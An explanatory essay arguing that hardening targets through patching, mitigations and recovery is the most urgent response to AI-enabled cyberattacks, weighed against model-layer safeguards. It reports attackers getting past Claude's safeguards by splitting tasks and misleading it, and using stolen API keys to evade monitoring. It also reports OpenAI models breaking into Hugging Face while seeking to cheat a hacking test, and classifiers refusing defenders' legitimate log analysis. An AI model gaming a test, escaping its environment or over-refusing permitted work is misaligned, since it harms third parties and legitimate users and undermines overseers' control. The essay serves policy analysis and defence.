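# Downstream cyber defence as the most urgent response to AI-enabled cyber risk

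## How attacks on software work and where they can be stopped

Downstream cyber defence means protecting the places where people build, run and attack software, rather than controlling the AI models that an attacker may use. It includes repairing code, installing updates, limiting what an intruder can reach and restoring systems after an attack. Most of this work predates modern AI, but it is now debated in AI policy because AI systems can find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks at low cost. Governments and companies have to decide how to divide their effort between restricting the models and strengthening the likely targets. The right split depends on how an attack unfolds and who can interrupt it.

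### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should not allow, such as reading another customer's records or running commands on somebody else's machine. Some official definitions are wider. NIST, the US standards agency, also counts weaknesses in an organisation's procedures and internal controls, such as never cancelling the passwords of departed staff. The narrow sense is useful in practice because it covers only the weaknesses that a change to the code can fix.

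An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability to break into or disrupt a system. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability, and it protects only the systems where someone has installed it.

A mitigation blocks or limits an attack without fixing the flaw it exploits. In 2019, a flaw in Apple's FaceTime let callers eavesdrop on the people they were calling, and Apple remotely disabled group calls. Users temporarily lost the feature, but Apple did not have to wait for them to install anything. *How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, 2026) cites the case in a survey of emergency measures for Project Zero, the Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software.

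CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists three meanings that security specialists give to "zero-day vulnerability": a flaw that neither the maker nor the public knows about, a flaw that becomes public before the maker hears of it, and a flaw that becomes public before a fix is available. For someone running the software, whether a patch exists matters more than who knew about the flaw first. In that sense, a zero-day is a vulnerability that has no patch yet. An n-day is a vulnerability that has a published patch but remains open on systems that have not installed it.

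### The life of one flaw

Quayside is a hypothetical web server, a program that answers browsers' requests for pages. A few volunteers maintain it, and tens of thousands of organisations run it. In 2023, one of the volunteers adds a file upload feature. The new code sets aside a fixed amount of memory for the file's name but never checks that the name fits. An overlong name overwrites neighbouring memory, and an attacker can craft one that makes the server run their commands. Nobody thought to test an overlong name, so the tests pass and the flaw stays in every copy of Quayside for three years.

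In 2026 a security researcher finds the mistake in Quayside and writes privately to the maintainers. This is day 0. Quayside now has a zero-day, and its users are safe only as long as no attacker finds the same mistake.

Silvanovich breaks patching into stages: triage, in which someone confirms the report and assigns it to a developer; writing the fix; testing; sometimes a review by business partners, such as mobile networks; delivery to users; and activation, which often requires a restart. In an emergency, triage and writing the fix usually go quickly. Testing and delivery take longer because a bad update can corrupt data or leave a device unable to start, and people whose software has broken after one security update are slower to install the next. Many makers therefore release updates gradually and watch for problems.

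Meanwhile the researcher requests a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number from a public catalogue that dates from 1999. The MITRE corporation runs the catalogue with US government sponsorship, and NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* sets out the procedure. MITRE or another authorised organisation, often a software maker, reserves a number, checks the description and publishes the entry. A maker that thinks the flaw is not real can have it marked as disputed. The number lets people confirm they are discussing the same flaw. For instance, CVE-2026-5194 is a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company's AI model, Mythos Preview, found it and built an exploit that would let an attacker host a convincing fake of a bank's website.

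A CVE number only identifies a flaw, and MITRE does not help anyone patch. The number of CVE entries is also a poor measure of danger. By one tally, it passed 100,000 for 2026 in mid-November, but attackers exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck reported in *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026).

On day 47 the maintainers release the patch and the CVE entry appears. Anyone can now compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. This opens the patch gap, the time between the moment outsiders can see a fix and its installation on a given system. Every system has its own:

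- A hosting company with automatic updates closes the gap overnight.
- A hospital tests each update against its booking system and restarts its servers once a month. It finishes on day 75.
- An engineering firm has Quayside inside a video-conferencing unit and must wait for the unit's manufacturer to pass the fix on. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, singled out this delay as one that greatly prolongs the life of flaws in components such as chip drivers.
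- A school runs Quayside on a machine that nobody has looked after since the technician left. It never installs the patch.

Specialists call the school's situation a "forever day". CERT/CC also uses the term for products whose maker has stopped supporting them or gone out of business. No patch will come for these products, and the owner can do little except isolate or retire them. Some operators choose to leave systems unpatched, which can be reasonable for safety-critical equipment if other protections are adequate.

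On day 55, a criminal group that has studied the patch finishes an exploit and scans the internet for servers still running the old version. The attack fails against the hosting company, but the hospital and the school lose control of their servers. The researcher behaved well and the maintainers were fairly prompt, but neither could install the patch for the hospital.

Real attacks can move faster. An AI agent built by the firm Hacktron found CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in software from BeyondTrust. Google's researchers saw one group of attackers using the flaw within four days of its publication and five more groups within seven (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

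### Coordinated disclosure and the 90-day limit

The researcher's private letter follows a custom called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker first, then publishes the details after a set time, whether or not a fix has appeared. Publishing immediately would reveal the flaw to attackers while every user was exposed, but if the details never came out, the maker could leave the flaw unfixed and users would not know to protect themselves.

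The usual compromise, as Anthropic describes it, is to make a flaw public 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after the patch if one arrives sooner. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* shortens the wait to seven days for flaws that attackers are already using. Project Zero can also wait longer when publication would do very wide harm, but it has granted only five such exceptions in 12 years.

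In November 2026 two prominent finders of software flaws shortened their disclosure deadlines within three days of each other. Project Zero had allowed 90 days for the fix and up to 30 more for users to install it. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the extra 30 days are gone. Details now come out on day 90 regardless, and the deadline falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. For reports made from January 2027, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets a deadline of 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest. The company explains that the old norms assumed fixes would move at human speed and two parties would rarely find the same bug independently, and AI has undermined both assumptions.

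The two policies differ on how to set deadlines and when to release technical details. Anthropic grades its deadlines by severity. Silvanovich rejects severity as a basis for deadlines because it affects how much damage a flaw can do, not whether attackers will find it. Anthropic also waits 30 days after a patch before sharing full technical details. Silvanovich sees no point in withholding them once a patch is out, because attackers with AI can recover them from the patch almost at once. Her argument on this point is stronger for capable attackers, as the Quayside story illustrates, but Anthropic's wait may still slow less capable ones.

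Software makers object that a deadline they cannot meet reveals unfixed flaws to attackers, and some of those Project Zero consulted feared that companies would stop trying to meet it. The gradual schedule is a concession to that worry. Anthropic makes a similar concession for flaws in critical infrastructure and technical standards, where it will negotiate the timetable. Maintainers may also need to warn some users before others. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's plan for AI-found flaws, which lets maintainers decide who learns first.

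### Attacks that need no flaw

Many intruders never use an exploit. Some buy an employee's password and log in as the employee would. Others send a deceptive email to persuade a clerk to type a password into a fake page or approve a payment. Others download a folder of customer records that an administrator has left open to the whole internet. In each case the software works as intended, so there is nothing to patch.

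A criminal took over a bank customer's email account and made spoof phone calls to set up a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Anthropic reports that its model helped the bank detect and stop the transfer. Patching the bank's own software would probably have made no difference.

The best-known figures on how break-ins begin come from an annual study of data breaches by the telecoms company Verizon. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches in the 2026 edition began with software flaws, while TechRadar's *Forget stolen passwords* puts the share for stolen login details at 13%. It was the first time in the study's 19 years that flaws ranked top. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the incidents date from November 2024 to October 2025, so they predate the AI models that caused most alarm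 in 2026.

Perfect patching would prevent many break-ins but far from all, since more than two thirds of the breaches began with something other than a software flaw. The 13% figure also covers only the first step of a breach. Verizon found misuse of login details at some stage in 39% of breaches, according to Passwork, which sells password-management software and so has an interest in the point. An intruder who enters through a flaw often needs a password to get further.

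### Where an attack can be stopped

An attack takes several steps, and different people can interrupt it at each. The break-in at the hospital offered five opportunities:

- The AI model and its provider. If the criminals used a commercial model to write their exploit, its provider might have trained it to refuse, filtered what went in and came out, spotted the suspicious account, or limited access to people it had vetted.
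- The software maker. Quayside's maintainers could have caught the missing check before release. They could also have built in a remote switch for turning uploads off, or made updates easier to install.
- The operator of the system. The hospital could have installed the patch sooner, or disabled uploads until it was ready. Against stolen passwords, it could require a second proof of identity at login.
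- The network around the system. A filter in front of the server could have rejected overlong file names. Barriers inside the network could have kept a captured web server away from patient records, and good logs might have shown staff that something was wrong.
- Recovery afterwards. With clean backups and a practised way of working on paper, the hospital could have kept treating patients while it rebuilt its systems.

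The provider's safeguards are model-layer measures, and everything from the software maker onwards is downstream defence. (Software engineers also use "downstream" in a different sense, for products that incorporate someone else's code.) One difference is that downstream defence still works when the attacker changes tools. Criminals refused by one company's model can switch to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, but a server patched against an exploit resists it whichever model or person wrote it.

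Recovery begins after the other defences have failed, and it can determine whether anyone gets hurt. When Britain's air traffic control system failed by accident in August 2023, the disruption was enormous, but every aircraft already in the air landed safely using backup communications and manual flying. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium* uses the episode to argue that societies have mostly avoided cyber catastrophe because they rarely entrust human safety entirely to computers. Healthcare is the exception, and the essay cites a University of Minnesota estimate that 42 to 67 US Medicare patients died between 2016 and 2021 as a result of ransomware attacks, in which criminals disable an organisation's systems and demand payment.

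Defenders also use AI models. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how the Chrome team uses Gemini to find, sort and patch flaws in the browser. Companies using an Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the tool's first three weeks, mostly in their own code. This is still downstream defence, because the protection remains in the repaired software whatever the attacker uses. But it also depends partly on providers' access rules. Anthropic lifts some of its misuse safeguards for security professionals it has verified, so a decision at the model layer helps determine which defenders can use these tools fully.

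## What the claim says and where it comes from

Downstream defence means strengthening the likely targets of cyberattacks. The claim is that this is the most urgent thing governments and companies can do about attackers who use AI. People who argue for downstream defence often mean something weaker or different.

### Three versions of the claim

- **Downstream defence is necessary.** Model-layer measures will let some attacks through, so somebody must also protect the targets.
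- **It should be the main defence.** Most of the protection, and so most of the money and effort, should go into the software, networks and organisations that attacks hit.
- **It should come first.** When downstream defence competes with another response for the same money, staff or political attention, the other response waits.

A government could accept that downstream defence is necessary and pay for hospital backups, yet still put most of its effort into controlling models. It could also put downstream defence first without making it the main defence, by running a six-month emergency patching campaign and then returning to model controls as its main policy. Evidence for one version of the claim may therefore give little support to another. For example, when someone tricks a model into writing an exploit, the incident shows that targets need their own protection, but not that protecting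 them should come before improving the model.

The claim that downstream defence is necessary now has wide support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) made societal resilience a fourth pillar of its research agenda because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of leading AI developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also treats resilience as a layer of protection on top of safeguards in models. It adds that there is little evidence of how well most resilience measures work against AI threats, though plans for responding to cyber incidents are relatively mature.

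This agreement does not extend to stronger versions of the claim. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, says that efforts to prepare society must "reinforce, not replace" the governance of advanced AI.

### Adapting to a capability that has already spread

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in detail that downstream measures are necessary. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability that has spread to a given extent. Suppose 10,000 people can use a model that writes working exploits. A "capability-modifying" intervention would weaken the model or reduce the number of people who can use it. Adaptation would change the rest of society so that the exploits do less damage, even if the model and the number of people who can use it stay the same.

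Climate policy has the same division, between cutting emissions and building flood defences. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion to the paper, adds the example of road safety. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Cars had gained seatbelts, airbags and crumple zones without becoming slower, and attitudes to drink-driving had changed.

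The paper divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Adaptation can interrupt any of the last three steps. One of the paper's examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure such as a power grid:

- Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or more costly. International agreements could help police to trace and prosecute the attackers, which might deter some groups from trying.
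- Defence assumes that the attack happens and tries to stop it from succeeding. The grid's operator could use AI to find and patch its own flaws, and exchange warnings with other operators.
- Remedy assumes that the attack has succeeded and limits the consequences. Hospitals with backup power can keep treating patients, and an operator that has practised restarting the grid can restore supply sooner.

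Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as examples and do not say how well each would work. Adaptation also includes measures outside downstream defence, such as a treaty on prosecuting cyberterrorists, which does not make any particular computer harder to attack.

They give three reasons why controlling capabilities cannot be enough. First, training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper, so more people can do it. The computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Second, safeguards fail, and anyone who holds a model's weights can often remove them cheaply. Third, restrictions block good uses along with bad ones.

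Even so, Bernardi and colleagues say that adaptation complements controls on capability and does not replace them. Their recommendations include a model-layer measure, asking companies to release their most advanced systems in stages so that society has more time to adapt. The later argument about urgency relies on the same idea, that restricting a model can allow more time for defence.

### Making downstream defence the main defence

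The second version of the claim comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The two Princeton computer scientists compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They also see it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic new policies. They explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

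They write that "the primary defenses against misuse must be located downstream of models." Their main reason is that whether a request is harmful depends on context the model often lacks. A request for a persuasive email, for example, can look the same whether the email is for marketing or phishing. They think training a model to refuse still hinders casual attackers somewhat, but the main protection has to be where the attack lands. For cyberattacks, they recommend strengthening existing programmes for finding vulnerabilities.

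They contrast this approach, which they call resilience, with nonproliferation, the policy of limiting powerful AI to a few actors through export controls, licences or bans on open-weight models. A society that relies on nonproliferation is badly exposed if somebody leaks a model's weights or an adversary learns to train its own. Resilience spreads protection across many places, so no single failure removes all of it.

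Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) explains that their forecast about jobs depends on slow adoption, while their argument about misuse depends on the offence-defence balance and on society's ability to build resilience. An attacker can do harm without first reorganising a company around AI. Somebody who expects AI to transform the economy within three years can therefore still accept their view of cyber defence.

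Slow adoption is a problem for that view, however. A hospital needs a budget, trained staff and new routines before it can use AI to defend itself, so the delays that hold back AI's economic effects also hold back defence, but they mostly don't affect attackers.

The two essays also differ in emphasis. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that advances in automated flaw-finding tend to favour defenders, and that restricting the technology would be counterproductive unless that balance changed. By 2026 they thought AI might change it, at least for a time. They recalled the early internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. People responded by improving software, testing and patching, not by restricting access to computers, but the transition was painful. Narayanan and Kapoor now accept that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short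 run, so it matters how defenders use the extra time.

### The case for acting first

The third version of the claim rests on an argument in the 2026 essay, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if nonproliferation can gain only a few months, the urgent priority is to invest in resilience before the capabilities become widely available. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this kind of preparation time an adaptation buffer.

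Suppose a company withholds a model that is very good at writing exploits, and an open-weight model will match it in six months. The restriction protects everyone for those six months, but it does little lasting good unless hospitals use the time to install overdue patches and test their backups. Otherwise, they will be just as vulnerable when the open-weight model appears, and the delay will have postponed most attacks rather than prevented them.

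Restrictions could still be useful even if the conditional is true. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. The conditional also doesn't settle what to do if restrictions could hold for ten years. For that case, they argue separately that lasting restrictions would require governments to license models and limit open-weight releases, which would increasingly restrict liberty.

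A short delay also limits what defenders can finish. Six months is long enough to disconnect a forgotten server but probably not to replace all of a hospital's old equipment. The conditional is therefore a stronger argument for quick measures than for starting slow ones immediately, since most of the slow ones' benefit will come after the delay has ended.

Similar views appeared in policy debates in the summer of 2026. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, criticised the US government for prioritising restrictions on models over help for critical infrastructure operators. It called for a shift towards fixing flaws and giving defenders AI tools and guidance. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, also called for swift action, warning in a joint statement that AI is shrinking the time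 between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). But they were addressing company boards and executives, who control their own networks and not the AI models. They did not rank downstream defence above restrictions on models.

### Urgency and importance

A response can be urgent without being especially important. If *H(t)* is the harm averted by starting the response after *t* months, then its importance is *H(0)*, the total harm averted by starting now. Its urgency after *t* months is *H(t) − H(t + 1)*, the harm added by waiting another month.

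Imagine two projects to protect a country's water utilities (the numbers are invented). The first replaces old control software over ten years. The second takes three months and disconnects pump controls that some utilities have left open to the internet. Criminals are preparing to attack those controls, and in six months it will be too late to protect them.

| Invented project | Harm averted if started now | If started after 1 month | If started after 6 months | Cost of each month's delay |
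|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace old software | $1,200 million | $1,198 million | $1,188 million | $2 million |
| Disconnect pump controls | $120 million | $100 million | $0 | $20 million |

Replacing the software is ten times as important as disconnecting the pumps but only a tenth as urgent. If one team has to do both jobs, it should disconnect the pumps first. That averts $120 million of harm, and the software project, starting three months late, averts another $1,194 million, for a total of $1,314 million. If the team starts with the software, it averts only $1,200 million, because that job takes ten years and the attack on the pumps will have happened long before it is finished.

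If the country could only ever do one project, it should choose the software. With two teams, it could start both today without having to decide which comes first.

Downstream defence can take priority over other responses only where they compete for the same limited resources. Much of the work can proceed at the same time, because the engineers who train a model to refuse requests are rarely the people who would otherwise patch a hospital's servers. The responses are more likely to compete for legislators' attention and public money.

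Urgency also depends on the particular measure. Both of the invented projects are downstream defence, yet delaying one does ten times as much damage as delaying the other. A model-layer measure can also be very urgent. A company that wants to keep a dangerous capability out of an open-weight model has to do so before release, because it cannot recall the weights afterwards.

### The argument in six premises

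Put together, the case for treating downstream defence as the most urgent response runs as follows:

1. Models cannot judge most misuse. Attackers and defenders often make the same request, and the model cannot see what they will do with the answer.
2. Capabilities spread within months. The Singapore Consensus puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability.
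3. Attackers now move faster than defenders install fixes. Many systems are still running the old version of a program when the first exploits arrive.
4. Fixing flaws, not finding them, is the bottleneck. AI can report flaws faster than people can check the reports, write patches and install them.
5. Downstream measures work whatever the source of the attack. That includes AI systems that have escaped from a test: Aspen Digital recounts how OpenAI's own models got out of one in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a large repository of AI models.
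6. Many organisations will not act unaided. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the under-defended. The US National Academies observe that incentives are often at odds with long-term resilience.

The conclusion is that governments and companies should start strengthening the targets now, and should prioritise that work over other responses when they compete.

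The premises support different parts of the claim. The premises that a model's judgement is limited and that a repaired system resists attacks from any source support making downstream defence the main defence, even if AI stopped improving. The case for urgency depends on how quickly capabilities spread, how quickly attackers use them and how slowly repairs arrive. If capabilities took ten years to spread, defenders would lose much less by waiting a month. The last premise concerns who has to act. If every school and hospital could be relied on to protect itself, governments would have much less reason to intervene.

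## What safeguards in a model can and cannot stop

The first premise in the case for downstream defence is that models cannot judge most misuse. This is largely true of a model that sees only the request. But the company running the model may also know who is asking, what else they have asked and how fast the requests are arriving. Some model-layer measures use that information, so the premise applies less to them.

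### Four kinds of safeguard

Trained refusal is part of the model itself. After a model has learned from a vast body of text, its developer trains it further by rewarding answers that people or other AI systems judge to be good. If refusing to steal a password earns a reward, the model becomes more likely to refuse similar requests. But the training doesn't guarantee refusal, so the model may still comply with an unfamiliar version of a request it would normally refuse.

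A classifier is a separate AI system that reads a model's inputs or outputs and blocks whatever looks dangerous. Anthropic trains the classifiers for its widely available Fable 5 model to sort cybersecurity requests into four groups. The classifiers are meant to block "prohibited use", which includes writing ransomware and sabotaging water supplies, and "high-risk dual use", which is work that security professionals do every day but that looks just like an attack, such as writing exploits. They are also meant to allow many "low-risk dual use" requests, which include finding flaws that other tools can already find, and to allow "benign use", which includes installing patches and investigating break-ins.

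In practice Anthropic also blocks many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Widening this margin stops more attackers but also blocks more legitimate users. Suppose, for illustration, that a model receives 10,000 security requests, 100 of them from attackers. A classifier that catches 90 of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the others will stop 495 harmless requests, more than five for every malicious one it catches. A wider margin might catch 97 of the attackers' requests but wrongly block 10% of the others, so catching seven more malicious requests would mean blocking another 495 harmless ones.

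Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for its earlier models. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers instead. SecurityWeek reported that at least 95% of sessions never triggered this switch. That figure covers all kinds of users, most of whom presumably never ask about exploits, so it is weak evidence of how often the classifiers interrupt security staff.

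Account monitoring looks at many requests together. The company records what each account does, software flags suspicious patterns, and staff investigate and can ban the account. Monitoring usually acts after the model has answered at least some of the requests.

With verified access, a company relaxes some of its other safeguards for customers who prove who they are. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, has three tiers and aims to answer applications within seven business days. Individual applicants can get only the lowest tier, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for the highest. Approved customers must normally let Anthropic keep their data so it can look for misuse.

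### The argument from context

The phishing email in Narayanan and Kapoor's example is one step in a longer attack on an employee of a large company. The attacker uses AI to scan social media profiles, pick out people who have posted personal details, write a tailored message to each of them, and get into the accounts of those who fall for it. Recruiters scan profiles and marketing teams write personalised emails for legitimate reasons. The steps become an attack because of how the attacker combines them, and the model has no access to that plan, which is in the attacker's own software.

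Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that controls inside the model will either block a lot of legitimate work or fail to stop people who put harmless-looking abilities to harmful use. They doubt that better training can fix this, because the request doesn't reveal the user's intentions. A model could judge intentions better with access to the user's personal information, but then a security failure could expose all of it. They would rather rely on filters for suspicious emails, browser warnings about fake websites and staff training, all of which were developed to defend against human attackers.

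The example is less convincing at its last step, because using a stolen password is suspicious in itself and a model could reasonably refuse to help. But the attacker could easily do that step without AI, so the refusal might not protect the victim.

A request to find flaws in a program is a harder case. Suppose a volunteer who maintains Quayside, the hypothetical web server, pastes its file upload code into a model and asks what is wrong with it. A criminal copies the same code from Quayside's public website and asks the same question. The correct answer to both is that the code doesn't check the length of the file's name. The maintainer needs that answer to write a patch, and the criminal needs it to write an exploit. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that could have either purpose. The word "my" doesn't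 show which, because anyone can copy public code.

Refusing also does more damage here than in the phishing example. A marketer who has to write an email without AI loses an hour. If the maintainer gets no answer, the flaw stays in Quayside, where the criminal may find it with another tool.

The companies that build the safeguards largely accept this. Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful uses of high-risk security work differ in who is doing the work and with whose authorisation. It therefore uses a rule for finding flaws that requires no knowledge of the user or their intentions. Fable 5 is supposed to find only flaws that other widely available models could also find. Refusing to tell the maintainer about Quayside's flaw would protect nobody if any criminal could find it with another model. But if only Fable 5 could find it, Anthropic would rather neither the maintainer nor a criminal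 got the answer. The rule therefore withholds the model's most valuable findings from the maintainer too, and Anthropic will have to keep relaxing it as other models improve.

Companies can also draw a line between finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it, though defenders sometimes need exploits too, for example to check that a patch works. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which the model's response depends on the user. When someone asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, the standard GPT-5.5 refuses and may offer to write a tool that checks for vulnerable versions instead. A verified defender gets the exploit and a test server to run it on, but the model refuses to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offers to a smaller group under stricter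 checks, will do that.

OpenAI says GPT-5.5-Cyber is meant to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, but not much more capable. The two models differ mainly in what OpenAI knows about the people using them. A company can therefore supply some of the context that a request lacks. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which is about the model alone.

Identity checks can confirm that someone works for a security firm more easily than that they have permission to test a particular website, and OpenAI says it needs more confidence on both points before it can widen access. A decision can also take seven business days, which is too long for a hospital that has just discovered an intruder. The hospital cannot always rely on a contractor's access either, because Anthropic requires approved firms to get separate approval before using the model on their customers' systems.

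### What monitoring saw in the 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its Claude models to break into organisations and steal information. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

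Much as Narayanan and Kapoor describe, the attackers' own software held the overall plan and gave Claude separate technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also misled Claude about the purpose of the work. Anthropic had trained Claude extensively to avoid harmful behaviour, but the training did not stop the campaign.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the group because its activity was sustained. At the busiest times, the accounts sent thousands of requests, several every second, which no person could do by hand. A safeguard that checks each request separately might detect only a routine test of a login page. Someone reviewing all the accounts' activity together could see the same customers testing systems at many unrelated organisations, then sorting the stolen data by its intelligence value.

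Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities. If Claude had only refused the group's requests, the group could have moved to another model without anyone warning its targets. But the detection came too late for the organisations the group had already broken into. This information also comes from Anthropic itself, which can report only the campaigns it has noticed.

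Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more cases, from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The tighter safeguards on those models may have worked, or attackers may have found the weaker models good enough. A French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

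Monitoring and identity checks work much less well when someone other than the customer is using the account. The activist's campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, so its requests arrived under the names of legitimate customers and blended in with their ordinary traffic. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used another stolen key for about three weeks.

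Anthropic has since tightened the rules for customers in its verification programme. API keys in the lowest tier now expire after seven days, and customers in that tier must stop using API keys by 15 December 2026. Under the seven-day limit, the ShinyHunters affiliates could not have used a key for three weeks, but the limit applies only to customers in the programme.

Limiting access to a model worked better in one of the 2026 cases. A Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. During these attempts, the criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days.

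### The Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face over a weekend in July 2026 gained access to some internal data and login details. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intrusion was flagged by the company's alert system, which uses a language model to separate real threats from routine noise. Staff then had to reconstruct the models' actions from a log of more than 17,000 events.

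Hugging Face first tried commercial models hosted by their providers. To analyse an attack, a model has to read the attacker's commands and exploit code, but the providers' safeguards blocked these. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the days it would usually have taken. Running the model in-house also meant Hugging Face did not have to send the login details in the log to another company.

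Here the safeguards blocked a defender because they detected attack commands and, without more context, could not distinguish someone investigating a break-in from an attacker. Anthropic classifies log analysis and incident response as benign, so blocking them would count as a mistake, though Hugging Face did not say which companies' models it had tried. Such mistakes are easy to make when a log is full of real attack code. In October 2026, Anthropic was still warning customers outside its verification programme that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis.

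Hugging Face first thought that its attacker might be a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, or an open-weight model without any. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken in during an internal test of their hacking ability. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse and left off the classifiers that it uses in its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) added in August that the model mainly responsible was a research model for internal use only. The models were looking for a way to cheat on the test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

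The safeguards were off during the attack, so the incident is not an example of an attacker defeating a commercial model's safeguards, and it cannot show how well they would have worked. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes it as a sign of how capable models have become, particularly without safeguards, which seems right.

The incident is better evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders. Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for the journal of the think tank CEPA, argues that AI defence can match AI offence if safeguards do not hinder it, and that governments should not rush to restrict models. He overstates the role of the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, when he says it succeeded in "defusing the danger". Hugging Face's alert system had already caught the intrusion, and GLM-5.2 was then used to reconstruct it.

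Hugging Face advised defenders to choose and test, before an emergency, a model that they can run themselves, but said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which relaxes safeguards only for known defenders. Some security firms that partner with OpenAI had already complained that its models refused legitimate questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), and OpenAI had introduced a more permissive model in April, three months before the attack.

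The order of events is also a reason to defend the target. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and published an account of it by 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm only on 19 July, and its staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

### Whether imperfect safeguards are worth having

A safeguard can be useful without stopping every attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that someone with little skill and a passing wish to hack their old school may give up after a few refusals. When refusals fail, a provider can still use its records to ban the attackers and warn their targets. Safeguards can also let a provider give more defenders access to a powerful model. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic credits its work on classifiers and other safeguards with letting it expand access.

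Unskilled attackers may also gain the most from AI. A state agency can hire a team of experts with or without a good model, whereas the French-speaking activist ran a campaign that would previously have taken several people. Refusals could prevent a lot of harm if they deter the people who most need the help. But they did not deter that activist, who had enough skill to build custom tools and find a steady supply of stolen keys.

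The usual reply is that the attackers who get past the safeguards are the most dangerous ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90 casual attackers would each break into one organisation and ten determined attackers would each break into 30. Without safeguards, they would have a total of 390 victims. If refusals deter every casual attacker, 300 victims remain. If monitoring also catches each determined attacker after 20 break-ins, 200 remain.

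In this example, refusals have saved 90 organisations and monitoring has saved 100, even though monitoring never caught an attacker before their twentieth victim. A provider might therefore do more good by detecting large campaigns a little sooner than by refusing a few more doubtful requests, and it would block fewer defenders. The two safeguards together still fail to protect more than half of the original victims.

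In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) rates safeguards on commercial models as only "modestly effective" and notes that sophisticated users can turn to open-weight models, which no provider can monitor. He concludes that managing this kind of misuse means dealing with its effects downstream.

That is a good reason to protect the targets, but not to remove the safeguards, since removing them would bring back the casual attackers. A hospital still should not count on the safeguards, because it cannot choose which model its attackers use, and a provider can ban only the attackers who use its own model.

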